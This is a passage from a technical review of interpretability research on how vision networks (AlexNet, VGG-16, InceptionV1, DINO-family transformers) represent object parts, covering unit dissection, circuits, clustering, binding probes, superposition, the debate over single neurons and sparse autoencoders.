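The labelling rules probably reduce the number of units counted as part detectors. A pixel on a cat's leg is labelled as cat, leg and a colour, but each unit receives only the label that fits it best. The label "leg" covers the legs of every animal in the collection, so a unit that responds only to cats' legs misses most of the area labelled "leg" and may be labelled as a cat unit or get no label. Some of the 114 object units in the same layer could be narrow part detectors like this. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method misses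 very specific concepts, concepts without a label and concepts that a group of units represents jointly.

They also tested whether single units deserve special attention at all. A layer with 256 units has 256 axes, one per unit, but any other set of perpendicular axes describes the same activations. Zhou and colleagues drew a random rotation Q, replaced the layer's activations f(x) with Q·f(x), and scored each rotated axis as if it were a unit. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it:

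g(Qᵀ·Q·f(x)) = g(f(x))

where g is the rest of the network. If concepts lay in arbitrary directions, the rotated axes would match as many of them as the original units. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, they matched 80% fewer. The number also fell in one trained on ImageNet, though less steeply. Training had therefore lined up concepts with individual units far more often than chance would.

The scene network can be about as accurate without the alignment. When Zhou and colleagues retrained its last layers, accuracy was 51.7% on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones. The rotation would not change a linear probe's accuracy either, since the probe can absorb Q into its weights. Unit counts and probe accuracy therefore measure different things, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

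Networks trained on scenes had more detectors overall than those trained on ImageNet, but fewer part detectors. Both results are consistent with the idea that networks tend to form units for the pieces of whatever people labelled, since the pieces of a scene are mostly whole objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives the example of a VGG-16 trained only on scene labels, in which one unit responds much more strongly to aeroplanes than to anything else.

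### Parts spread over several filters

Wang and colleagues held that a network represents a part by the joint activity of many filters. At each position of a feature map, the activations of all the filters form a vector. They collected these vectors from many pictures of one kind of object, scaled each to length one and grouped similar ones. The centre of each cluster then served as a detector, which fires wherever a vector comes close enough to it. As they expected, these detectors located points on cars better than single filters did. The scaling was essential, which suggests that the information lies in the proportions between the activations rather than in their strength.

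They densely labelled six kinds of vehicle for a larger test. Across 35 car parts, the best cluster for each part had a mean average precision of 0.53, compared with 0.36 for the best single filter. Aeroplanes were harder, at 0.37 for clusters and 0.28 for single filters. Single filters already did well on bicycles, at 0.75, compared with 0.83 for clusters. The test required only rough location, since a detection could count if it was within a quarter of the image's shorter side of the true position.

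Clusters don't match named parts one to one either. Most responded to one to three similar-looking parts. One responded to both side and front windows, and others responded to sky or railway tracks. Many clusters also depended on viewpoint. Testing each viewpoint separately and keeping the best result raised the clusters' mean score on the seven car points from 0.45 to 0.67, and that of single filters from 0.38 to 0.58. The network may represent something closer to "a wheel seen from the side" than to "a wheel".

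*Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) addresses the opposite problem, that a single filter often responds to several parts. For example, a filter might respond to both the head and the neck of a horse. Without using part labels, the method splits each filter's activation peaks into a set number of patterns (20 or 40 for VGG-16, depending on the layer). It keeps patterns whose positions are stable relative to patterns in the layer above, and treats the remaining peaks as noise. In the resulting graph, each node is a part pattern, and the links record which patterns occur together and where.

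To test the nodes, they measured how much the distance between a node's position and landmarks such as a bird's head varied across images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. The variation was 0.064 for nodes and 0.140 for raw filters in VGG-16, and 0.085 and 0.133 in ResNet-50. With three labelled heads, a detector built from the nodes located birds' heads with a mean error of 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the best of nine alternatives. However, the graph is a decoder with its own spatial model, fitted separately to each kind of object, so some of the nodes' stability comes from that model rather than from the network.

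### The car detector in InceptionV1

All of these methods compare activations with labels. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead examined the weights between units in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, to see how it builds one feature from others. They call a set of linked units and the weights between them a circuit.

In one of its middle layers, they found a unit that responds to cars. Its main inputs are units in the preceding layer for windows, car bodies and wheels. A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each input unit at each position in its field, so one can write the car unit's activation roughly as

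car = max(0, Σₚ [a(p)·window(p) + b(p)·body(p) + c(p)·wheel(p)] + smaller terms)

where p runs over the positions in the field. The window weights a(p) are high at the top of the field and the wheel weights c(p) are high at the bottom. The sum is therefore largest where windows appear above wheels. The front of a house has windows but no wheels and supplies only part of it. This is much like a deformable part model, which also adds up matches for parts in their expected places, but here nobody designed the parts or the arrangement.

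The circuit shows how the network uses parts to recognise an object, which the counts do not. It is a single example, though, and Olah and colleagues didn't score the window and wheel units against part masks, so we don't know how often these units fire on other things. They ran their full set of tests, including rebuilding the feature by hand, on curve detectors. For animals, there is some evidence from intervention. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports that removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

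The next layer of InceptionV1 has no comparable car unit. Its weights spread the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs, an example of superposition. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units and does little harm, because cars and dogs seldom appear together. Someone counting car units would find one in the first of these layers and perhaps none in the second, although the second still carries the feature. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well.

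Later researchers have automated much of this work. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, to the same network. The autoencoders recovered known curve detectors and found others for orientations that no single unit covered. There could also be part detectors that no single unit captures. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces circuits for individual visual concepts automatically, and describes such research as still more limited for vision than for language models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska, 2026) extends the tracing of connections to vision transformers. The method removes an object from a photograph, fills in the gap, and restores the original activations along selected connections to find a set that recovers the model's behaviour.

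### Training filters to respond to one part

Engineers can also push filters towards parts during training. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a term to the training loss that does this without part labels. For a feature map of n by n positions, they define n² templates, one for each place where a part might be. A template's value at a position d steps from its centre, counted along rows and columns, is

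τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

where τ is a small positive constant. The value is highest at the centre, falls to zero a quarter of the map away and reaches its minimum at half the map. One further template is −τ everywhere and represents the absence of the part. The new loss is the negative of the mutual information between the filter's feature maps and the templates. To reduce it, a filter has to fire on a single kind of object and at a single place in each image. The network also masks out activations far from the strongest peak before passing the map on.

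Zhang, Wu and Zhu scored each filter by how often it overlapped its best-matching part by more than 0.2, a stricter threshold than Network Dissection's 0.04. For VGG-16 networks that each recognised one kind of animal, the mean score rose from 0.495 to 0.770, and for AlexNet from 0.348 to 0.654. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% when it had to tell one kind of animal from everything else, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% when it had to sort six kinds.

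Part of the gain in the overlap scores comes from scoring the feature maps after masking, because a compact blob fits a compact part more easily than scattered activations do. The team also merged the labels into four or five large parts per animal, such as head and torso, and most of their filters came to detect heads. They did not test residual networks, whose shortcut connections mix the patterns of different filters. Because the loss assigns each filter in a layer to a part, the modified network has an explicit part representation, though no label determines which part a filter represents.

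### What the low counts show

The figure of 34 parts out of 105 could be too high or too low. The test helped the network in several ways. It used cropped objects from the network's training images, the regressors learned from part labels, and the genetic algorithm chose its groups by their scores on the same photographs used for the final result. A test on new, uncropped photographs would probably have found fewer detectors.

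PASCAL-Part's divisions also made some part filters harder to identify. It treats an animal's torso as one part, but the annotators found separate filters for the belly and the back, so a list with different divisions would have given a different count. The low share of part filters for any one kind of object is partly to be expected, since the network has 256 filters for 20 kinds of object, and a filter for bus windows need not respond to cats. But a better list would not remove the main finding, because the annotators could name anything they liked and still found no consistent subject for most filters.

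The tests also limited how filters could combine. The genetic algorithm pools the detections of a group, so a peak in any one filter counts as a detection of the part, and one filter's activation cannot count as evidence against another's. In the sum-and-difference code described earlier, the first unit fires on both wheels and windows, and pooling it with the second does not remove the window detections. A linear probe can weight the two units so that the response to windows cancels. Low counts are therefore evidence that few parts have their own unit or pool of units, but much weaker evidence about whether the layer as a whole carries the parts.

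Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues list headlights among the parts that AlexNet's filters represent poorly. In Wang and colleagues' tests of VGG-16, a linear classifier on all the filters scored twice as high on headlights as the best single filter.

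## Part structure in vision transformers

Researchers looked for parts in convolutional networks mostly one filter at a time. In vision transformers, they usually compare whole patch tokens, so a part can appear as a direction or a cluster even if no single neuron responds to it. Much of the evidence comes from the DINO family of models, which learn from images without labels.

DINO training uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives large crops of an image, and the student receives both large and small ones. Each copy converts a crop into probabilities over a long list of learned categories that have no assigned meaning. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities for one crop, pₛ, match the teacher's for a different crop of the same image, pₜ:

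loss = −Σₖ pₜ(k) · log pₛ(k)

where k runs over the categories. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. No term in the loss refers to parts. But a small crop may contain only a dog's head, and the student's output for it must then match the teacher's for most of the dog, which may encourage features that tie heads to dogs.

### Parts as directions and clusters

The directions described earlier, which match ears across species and wheels across vehicles, are principal components of the patch tokens of DINOv2, the second model in the family. *DINOv2* (2023) removed the background patches from related photographs, computed the components from the remaining patches and coloured each patch by its values on the first three components. The same parts received matching colours across poses and styles, although the model was not trained to find parts. The paper also matched patches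 between pairs of images by the distance between their tokens, which paired the wing of a plane with the wing of a bird. However, attention mixes content between patches, so two matching wheel tokens may be similar partly because of the vehicles around them.

*DINOv3* (2025) shows sharper and less noisy maps from the next model. Its developers tried all 48 ways of mapping three components to colours and published the most visually compelling one. This choice changes only the colours, but a few striking pictures can't show how often a component fails to match the part it seems to represent.

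How a vision transformer is trained affects how clearly its features show object parts. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021) compares two transformers with the same architecture, trained on the same ImageNet photographs, one with class labels and the other with DINO. Using 50 pictures of five kinds of animal, it plots each patch's key, the vector that other tokens' queries are compared with during attention, in two dimensions. The DINO keys group by body part across species, while the label-trained model's keys group by species regardless of body part. The plot shows only the strongest similarities, though, so a linear probe might still separate heads from legs in the label-trained model.

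The same work turns the DINO keys into a method for finding parts without labels:

1. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the keys from all the images into groups.
2. A group counts as part of the object if the classification token pays its patches enough attention in most of the images.
3. The algorithm runs again on the object's patches alone and sorts them into as many parts as the user requests. A last step tidies the edges.

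The method needs only two images. Given images of a bicycle and a unicycle, it matched their tyres, spokes, frames and saddles. It puts each patch in exactly one group, whereas a sparse autoencoder can assign several features to the same patch.

*Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) scored this kind of clustering against part labels and landmarks. One of its measures, the adjusted Rand index, is based on how often the clusters and the labels agree on whether two pixels belong together. Random clusters score about 0 and perfect ones 100. Clustering DINOv2 patches scored 35 on birds with 16 clusters, 55 on one division of PartImageNet with 8 clusters, and almost exactly 0 on human faces.

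They attribute part of the problem to the square grid. Of 26,459 patches on objects, 22% contained pixels from more than one part, and the nearer a patch was to a boundary, the less clearly its token matched any single part. Their own method, Part-DINO, first divides the object along edges in image contrast, then averages the DINO features within each region and clusters the averages. This raised the scores to 46 on birds, 63 on PartImageNet, and between 25 and 32 on faces. On a second measure, normalised mutual information, it did worse than plain clustering on that division of PartImageNet, by 10 points with 50 clusters. Both methods received the object's outline from a separate segmentation model. They also need the number of parts in advance, and their clusters have no names. The experiments suggest that DINO tokens encode a part's identity better than its exact edges.

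### Whether two patches belong to one object

If a photograph shows two cars, knowing that a patch shows a wheel does not tell us which car the wheel belongs to. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether patch tokens carry information about which object a patch belongs to. They trained probes on pairs of tokens to predict whether the two patches lie on the same object.

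A linear probe is the wrong tool for this. It adds up a score for each patch and compares the total with a threshold t. Suppose patches on one deer score a and patches on another score c. To accept pairs from the same deer, the probe needs 2a > t and 2c > t. But then a + c > t, so it also accepts a pair with one patch from each deer. The exclusive-or code described earlier defeats a linear probe in the same way. The main probe was therefore quadratic:

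probability of same object = σ((W₁x) · (W₂y) + b)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ map each token to a shorter vector, the dot product measures how well the two vectors match, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Attention compares tokens in much the same way, so a later layer could in principle use whatever the probe finds.

The probe reached 90.2% accuracy on the tokens of DINOv2-Large about three-quarters of the way through the network. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The probe reached 84.2% on a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9% on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and 76.3% on a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden squares of an image. All four models are transformers, so the architecture alone does not produce the information about whether two patches belong to the same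 object.

The probe uses more than the object's class, since a version that classified each patch and then compared the classes did worse. In a test image with three red cars, two of them identical, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the cars, while the later layers increasingly grouped them together.

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each token that the probe uses among the patches of an image, then retrained small networks to outline regions from the altered tokens. Mean overlap with the correct regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for categories and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. Replacing this part with its average across each object's patches instead raised overlap for individual objects to 37.0%. Shuffling also worsened DINO's own training loss. However, the team says it has not established a causal link between grouping and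 performance, and the signal's correlation with attention weights was modest, about 0.2 or less in the examples the team gives.

None of this shows that the tokens represent parts. A network that gave every patch of a dog the same token would pass the test, because the dog's head and tail belong to one object, but its tokens would contain no information about the dog's parts. Li and colleagues treat each token as the sum of a feature component, which covers properties such as texture and shape, and a binding component, which marks the patches that belong together. They call this a simplification. If it holds, the feature component encodes what each part is, and the binding component encodes which object it belongs to. Counting the wheels on one car requires both, but the probe measures only the binding component.

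### Comparison with human grouping

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) asked 72 students a similar question in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*. The students saw two dots on a photograph and pressed a button to say whether both were on the same object. They were right 90% of the time across 1,020 combinations of image and dot position. The researchers then trained a small two-layer network on about 30,000 other examples to answer the same question from the tokens at the two positions.

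| Training | Same-object probe (large models, best layer) | Two-dot task (base models, last layer) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer | 72.6% | 50% |
| DINOv3 | – | 91.9% |
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Original DINO | – | 76.5% |
| Masked autoencoder | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 70.6% to 72.2% |

DINOv2 does well on both tests, but the ranking of the masked autoencoder and the label-trained models reverses between them. The choice of layer probably explains some of this. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) probed a label-trained transformer for the contours that people draw in photographs. The probe's average precision was 0.83 at layer 5 of 12 but only 0.62 at the last layer, barely above the 0.59 for an untrained copy. The label-trained model in the same-object test also peaked less than halfway through its layers, so testing the last layer disadvantages such models.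 The decoders differ too, and a two-layer network may extract information from a masked autoencoder that a quadratic probe misses. Masked autoencoders' low score in the first test is therefore weak evidence that they lack object structure.

The original DINO, trained on fewer images than its successors, beat the label-trained models by only about 4 to 6 points. Most of DINOv3's lead must come from later changes, including more data and new training methods, although more data did little for the label-trained models. Adeli and colleagues also retrained four label-trained models, two transformers and two convolutional networks, to reproduce DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches. The models' accuracy rose by roughly 8 to 18 points, which supports the idea that the useful information lies in how patches resemble one another.

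The students' reaction times are slightly more relevant to parts. Students answered faster when both dots were on the same object, but slowed down when the dots on it were far apart or on parts with different textures. DINOv3's tokens predicted these times better than any other model's, though not as well as the consistency between students would allow. The experiment varied the distance between the dots and whether they were on the same object, but not whether they were on the same part, so it can't show whether the model's predicted times increase at the same part boundaries as people's reaction times.

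### Rearranging the pieces

Representing parts is of limited use without representing their arrangement, as Biederman's cup and pail show. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests sensitivity to arrangement with pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A classifier that only tallies local textures would label both pictures the same.

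The test has 72 pairs of pictures and nine kinds of animal, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. Guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9). DINOv2-Base scored 61%, a transformer trained on labels 24% and ResNet-50 17%. SigLIP, which learns from images paired with text, has the same architecture as the label-trained transformer and slightly lower ImageNet accuracy, but it scored 78%. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model uses the arrangement of parts.

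To test whether models pass by using the seams where pieces meet, Doshi and colleagues tried BagNets, convolutional networks that never combine information from regions more than 33 pixels wide. These got up to 61% on ImageNet but no more than 5.5% on the anagrams. They also limited which patches could exchange information in a chosen layer of DINOv2. The score dropped sharply when each patch could attend only to others within one or two squares, most of all in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each could attend only to patches farther away.

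The test's square pieces cut across ears and legs, and Doshi and colleagues say that it does not directly probe how models compose objects from parts. A network could pass it by recognising the outline of the whole animal. In one of the best models, the early layers represented pictures more similarly if they shared pieces, but by the end of the network sharing pieces made no difference. ResNet-50 did not show this shift. The shift is a reason to look for parts in a strong model's earlier layers as well as in its final representation of the image.

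### Registers as a stage for parts

Clustering and probes find part structure from outside the model. With RATS, the model with registers described earlier, Yang and colleagues tried to build a stage for part structure into the model without using part labels. They kept the DINO loss and replaced the usual attention step in each layer with three smaller ones.

1. *Compress.* Each register gathers a weighted average from the patches: R′ = softmax(Q_R·K_Pᵀ/√d)·V_P
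2. *Communicate.* The registers exchange information with one another, without any new learned weights: R″ = softmax(R′·R′ᵀ/√d)·R′
3. *Broadcast.* Each patch collects a weighted average from the updated registers: O_P = softmax(Q_P·R″ᵀ/√d)·R″

Here the network compares the queries Q with the keys K to set the attention weights, which it uses to average the values V. The subscripts R and P stand for registers and patches, and d is the length of each vector. The model divides its registers among attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. With 192 registers and 12 heads, each head has 16 of its own, and registers in different heads do not interact within the step. When every head could use all the registers, the segmentation scores fell.

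To draw a map of parts, the team assigned each patch to the register it most resembles. They matched each region on the map to the labelled region it overlaps most, then averaged the overlaps. They compared RATS with other methods, including AdaSlot, in which a set of vectors, called slots, compete to represent regions of the image.

| Model | Registers or slots | PartImageNet | Average of five datasets |
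|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSlot | 33 | 30.7 | 27.5 |
| RATS | 12 | 41.1 | 32.1 |
| RATS | 33 | 46.9 | 37.3 |
| RATS | 192 | 48.8 | 39.5 |

Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 12 points when comparing their 192 registers with AdaSlot's 33 slots. With 33 registers and 33 slots, the gain is about 10. More segments tend to raise the score because it is many-to-one, meaning that several regions on the map can be credited to the same labelled part. If every patch were its own region, each would be credited to whichever part covers most of it, and the score would be close to perfect even if the model encoded no information about parts. RATS with 192 registers scored 19.6 on the adjusted Rand index, which penalises splitting a part into pieces, and AdaSlot scored 19.3.

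RATS has a real advantage, since it beats AdaSlot's 33 slots even with 12 registers. But the advantage looks smaller under stricter scoring. If each labelled region can be matched with only one region on the map, the score of a small RATS model with 96 registers drops from 45.7 to 30.8 on PartImageNet. Under this rule, with six segments each, RATS averaged 23.1 across the five datasets and a plain DINO transformer of the same size averaged 19.3.

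To test whether the registers stand for semantic parts, Yang and colleagues grouped register vectors into a dictionary of 4,096 entries and named each entry after the PartImageNet part its registers attended to most often. Some entries worked well across categories, such as a car-tyre entry that also responded to bicycle wheels. On average, though, only about 32% of an entry's registers attended to the part it was named after, compared with 15% for a random baseline. The team acknowledges that the regions reflect what tends to appear together and may not be parts a person would name. Longer training did not fix this, as the segmentation scores peaked after about 160 to 180 passes through the data and then declined.

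The explicit stage also has a drawback, because all information has to pass through a few registers. The version of RATS adapted to detect objects and label scenes therefore restores direct attention between patches. This lets information bypass the registers, so the model's output no longer has to depend on them.

### Slots for objects and parts

Even a perfect set of part regions would not show which parts belong to which object. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) tried to represent both parts and objects with slots, using frozen DINOv2 features. Their top-down model first divides the image among 7 object slots, then divides each object's region among 4 part slots. Their bottom-up model starts with 32 part slots and groups them into 7 objects. Both models learn without part labels, by reconstructing the DINOv2 features from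 the slots at each level.

On PACO, a dataset with labelled parts of everyday objects, the top-down model found 2.2% of the parts and the bottom-up model found 1.7%. A part counted as found if a slot's region overlapped it by at least half. When a model found both a part and its object, it linked them correctly at least 96% of the time, but these cases cover fewer than 1% of the labelled parts. The overlap threshold is much stricter than RATS's many-to-one score, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, both models missed about 98% of the labelled parts, so they did not recover the structure that people see.

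The slots were still of some use when Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues fed them to a language model that answered questions about images. With the top-down model's 28 part slots, it answered 48.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.1% for 35 slots without a hierarchy. The original DINOv2 patches, with no grouping, did better than any of the slots, at 49.3%, and also produced better captions. In this case, making the structure explicit lost information that the language model could use.

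Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training objective. A chair can be divided into a back, a seat and legs, or into many surfaces and edges, or left as one object, and its features can be reconstructed from any of these. They suggest adding signals that favour one division over the others, such as language, partial labels or motion in video.

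## Whether hidden part representations can be interpreted

Probes and clusters show that hidden layers carry information about parts. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that anyone can tell, by looking at those layers, which parts a model used to recognise a particular car. The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. Part information is spread over many units, so no single unit shows whether a part is present.
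2. Nothing in the network links a pattern of activations to the name of a part.
3. A part that a probe can read may play no role in the decision.

The last premise would be enough by itself, because knowing which parts a layer represents does not tell us which parts the model used. The other two premises make it hard even to list the parts that a layer represents.

### Three parts in two dimensions

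The sum-and-difference code described earlier spreads two parts over two units without losing information. Superposition goes further by coding more features than the layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues set out the standard account in 2022. According to the summary of it in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, provided the feature directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are active at once.

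The smallest example has three parts and two units. Give the wheel, the window and the door these directions:

wheel = (1, 0), window = (−1/2, √3/2), door = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each has length one, and they lie 120 degrees apart. The layer's activations h are the sum of the directions of whichever parts are present. To read a part, take the dot product of h with the part's direction d and set negative results to zero:

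reading = max(0, d · h)

The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2.

| Parts present | h | Wheel reading | Window reading | Door reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel and window | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one part is present, its reading is 1. When two are present, each reading falls to 1/2, so a threshold of 1/4 still identifies both. When all three are present, they cancel, and the layer is in the same state as when no part is present. The exclusive-or code only needed a stronger decoder, but no decoder can distinguish a complete car from an empty street using this layer.

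In this arrangement the first unit happens to lie along the wheel direction, so it detects wheels. Rotating all three directions by 45 degrees leaves every reading unchanged, but the first unit then responds to wheels and doors, and the second to wheels and windows.

Superposition causes little interference between features that seldom occur together, which is why Olah and colleagues thought that a network could mix cars with dogs. The same should hold for most parts of a single object. A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, windows and doors at once, but they mostly appear at different positions, so most patch tokens need to represent only one part. The main exceptions are patches that straddle a boundary, about a fifth of those that Rawlekar and colleagues examined, and tokens that have taken in information from their neighbours through attention.

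The trouble starts when the network merges positions. Suppose that it averages the tokens of a car, and that 20% of them show wheels, 30% windows and 50% doors. The wheel reading of the average is

max(0, 0.2 − 0.3/2 − 0.5/2) = 0

so the wheels vanish although they cover a fifth of the car. If parts are in superposition, a single vector for the whole image is a worse place to look for them than the map of tokens it came from.

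Real layers have far more than two dimensions. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional layer typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√768, or 0.036, instead of 0.5. When eight features are active at full strength, seven of them together change the reading of the eighth by roughly √7 × 0.036, or 0.1, which is too little to hide a part. However, Fel, Wang and colleagues found clusters of features in DINOv2 whose directions overlap more than random ones would, so related parts may interfere with each other more than this estimate suggests. Even so, superposition in a large layer mainly makes parts hard to identify by reading one unit at a time, and a linear probe can still recover them.

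### The dispute over single neurons

The best-known example of superposition in a vision model was the car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to spread over units for dogs. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He now argues that no later unit uses the combination of dog units, so the network was not storing the car there for later. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. Another famous case is a unit that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes its behaviour to a V shape that cats and cars share.

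Cammarata's main new evidence about vision comes from retraining InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no easily interpreted neurons in the original network's last layer. He added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds, but they did not combine unrelated things.

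If this holds up, the low counts of part detectors in AlexNet and VGG-16 may partly reflect old architectures. Testing this would require scoring the retrained network against part masks, because "easy to interpret" is a looser standard than overlap with a labelled part such as a wheel, and one would expect neurons in the last layer to represent kinds of car more than car parts.

An earlier result on the original InceptionV1 is harder to fit into Cammarata's account. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that some neurons nobody could interpret contribute to interpretable features. Those neurons are in early layers, but Cammarata blames architectural problems that affected later layers. Still, a curve whose orientation falls between those of two detectors may activate both, and a feature spread over two closely related neurons is hardly an arbitrary mixture.

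The rest of the evidence from neurons comes from language models. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that in one language model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. A neuron that represents one thing when positive and another when negative therefore counts as two poles with one main function each. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts.

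In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to a language model's output as well as what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Annotators in the study by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter in AlexNet that fires on wheels, legs and paws. Its output might be similarly simple, such as evidence for something that supports an object from below, but this is a guess, since nobody in that study traced the filter's outgoing weights.

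Other work on language models measures how many neurons matter at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion to the essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open language models at the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there are more neurons to interpret even if each one is clear.

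Outside critics were harsher. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

For object parts, it is more important to distinguish the claim that each neuron has one job from the claim that each part has one neuron. Cammarata defends the first, but the sceptic only needs to deny the second. A network could have one neuron for bicycle wheels, another for car wheels seen from the side and a third for wheels seen at an angle. All three would be fully interpretable, but none would show by itself whether a wheel is present. Shone and Dunlap found something similar with facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related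 concepts. If vision models work this way too, part information is spread over several units, but people could find those units and add up their activations.

The two sides also measure different things. In the studies of transformers, a neuron is a hidden unit of the small network in each layer, whereas Fel, Wang and colleagues examined the tokens that these networks update. They scored how far each feature direction in DINOv2 concentrates on a few of a token's 768 numbers. A direction along a single number would score 1 and a random one about 0.2. The features scored only slightly above random. Their method builds each direction as a blend of real tokens, which probably makes it harder to find directions that lie along one number. Even without this bias, a transformer could have readable neurons while the individual numbers in its tokens are unreadable.

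### Features without names

Researchers who have part masks can train a probe to detect a named part, such as a wheel. But Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that such a probe can follow only attributes that people have annotated. Sparse autoencoders instead find recurring patterns without labels, and researchers name the patterns afterwards.

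Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the simplest kind. It turns a token x into a long list of entries z and then rebuilds the token from them:

z = max(0, W₁·x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂·z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σₖ |zₖ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt token. The second penalises active entries, so that most entries stay at zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one entry, and the columns form the dictionary. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the largest few entries.

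The three-part example shows why this can work. If every token shows one part, and the autoencoder may use only one entry per token, it can rebuild all the tokens perfectly only if its entries point along the wheel, window and door directions. It then finds parts that no single unit represents. But if wheels and windows always appeared in the same token, the autoencoder would receive only their sum and would learn one entry for the pair. An autoencoder trained on patch tokens therefore has a better chance of separating parts than one trained on a single vector per image.

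Olson and colleagues trained theirs on DINOv2's classification token. In layer 36 of 40, they found 90 features that each responded to all the ImageNet categories in some larger group, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to no others. But they searched for features that matched groups of categories, so they would have missed a feature for fins.

Fel, Wang and colleagues built a much larger dictionary from all the tokens of DINOv2-Base. It has 32,000 entries, of which eight on average are active for each 768-number token. After training on 1.4 million images, it accounted for just over 88% of the variation in the tokens. When they trained a linear classifier for ImageNet, the entries that mattered most for a category usually included some for the object, some for its parts, and a stranger kind that they call "Elsewhere" features. In pictures of rabbits, such a feature fires on the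 patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit. When they removed the rabbit, the feature stopped firing.

These features can mislead anyone who names entries by looking at where they fire. The patches of grass carry the information that a rabbit is nearby, but a heat map would suggest that the model recognised the rabbit by the grass. The same could happen with parts, since attention lets a token over a car door carry information about the wheels.

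Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that the learned features can also change with the random seed. They trained the same autoencoder on the same DINOv2 tokens several times, changing only the seed. They then matched the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions. A common design that keeps only the largest activations scored 0.54. In one run, the second most important feature for recognising rabbits had no close counterpart in the other. If a "rabbit ear" feature appears with some seeds but not others, it is hard to claim that it is a component of the model.

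Their remedy is to require each entry to be a blend of real tokens, give or take a small deviation:

D = W·C + Λ

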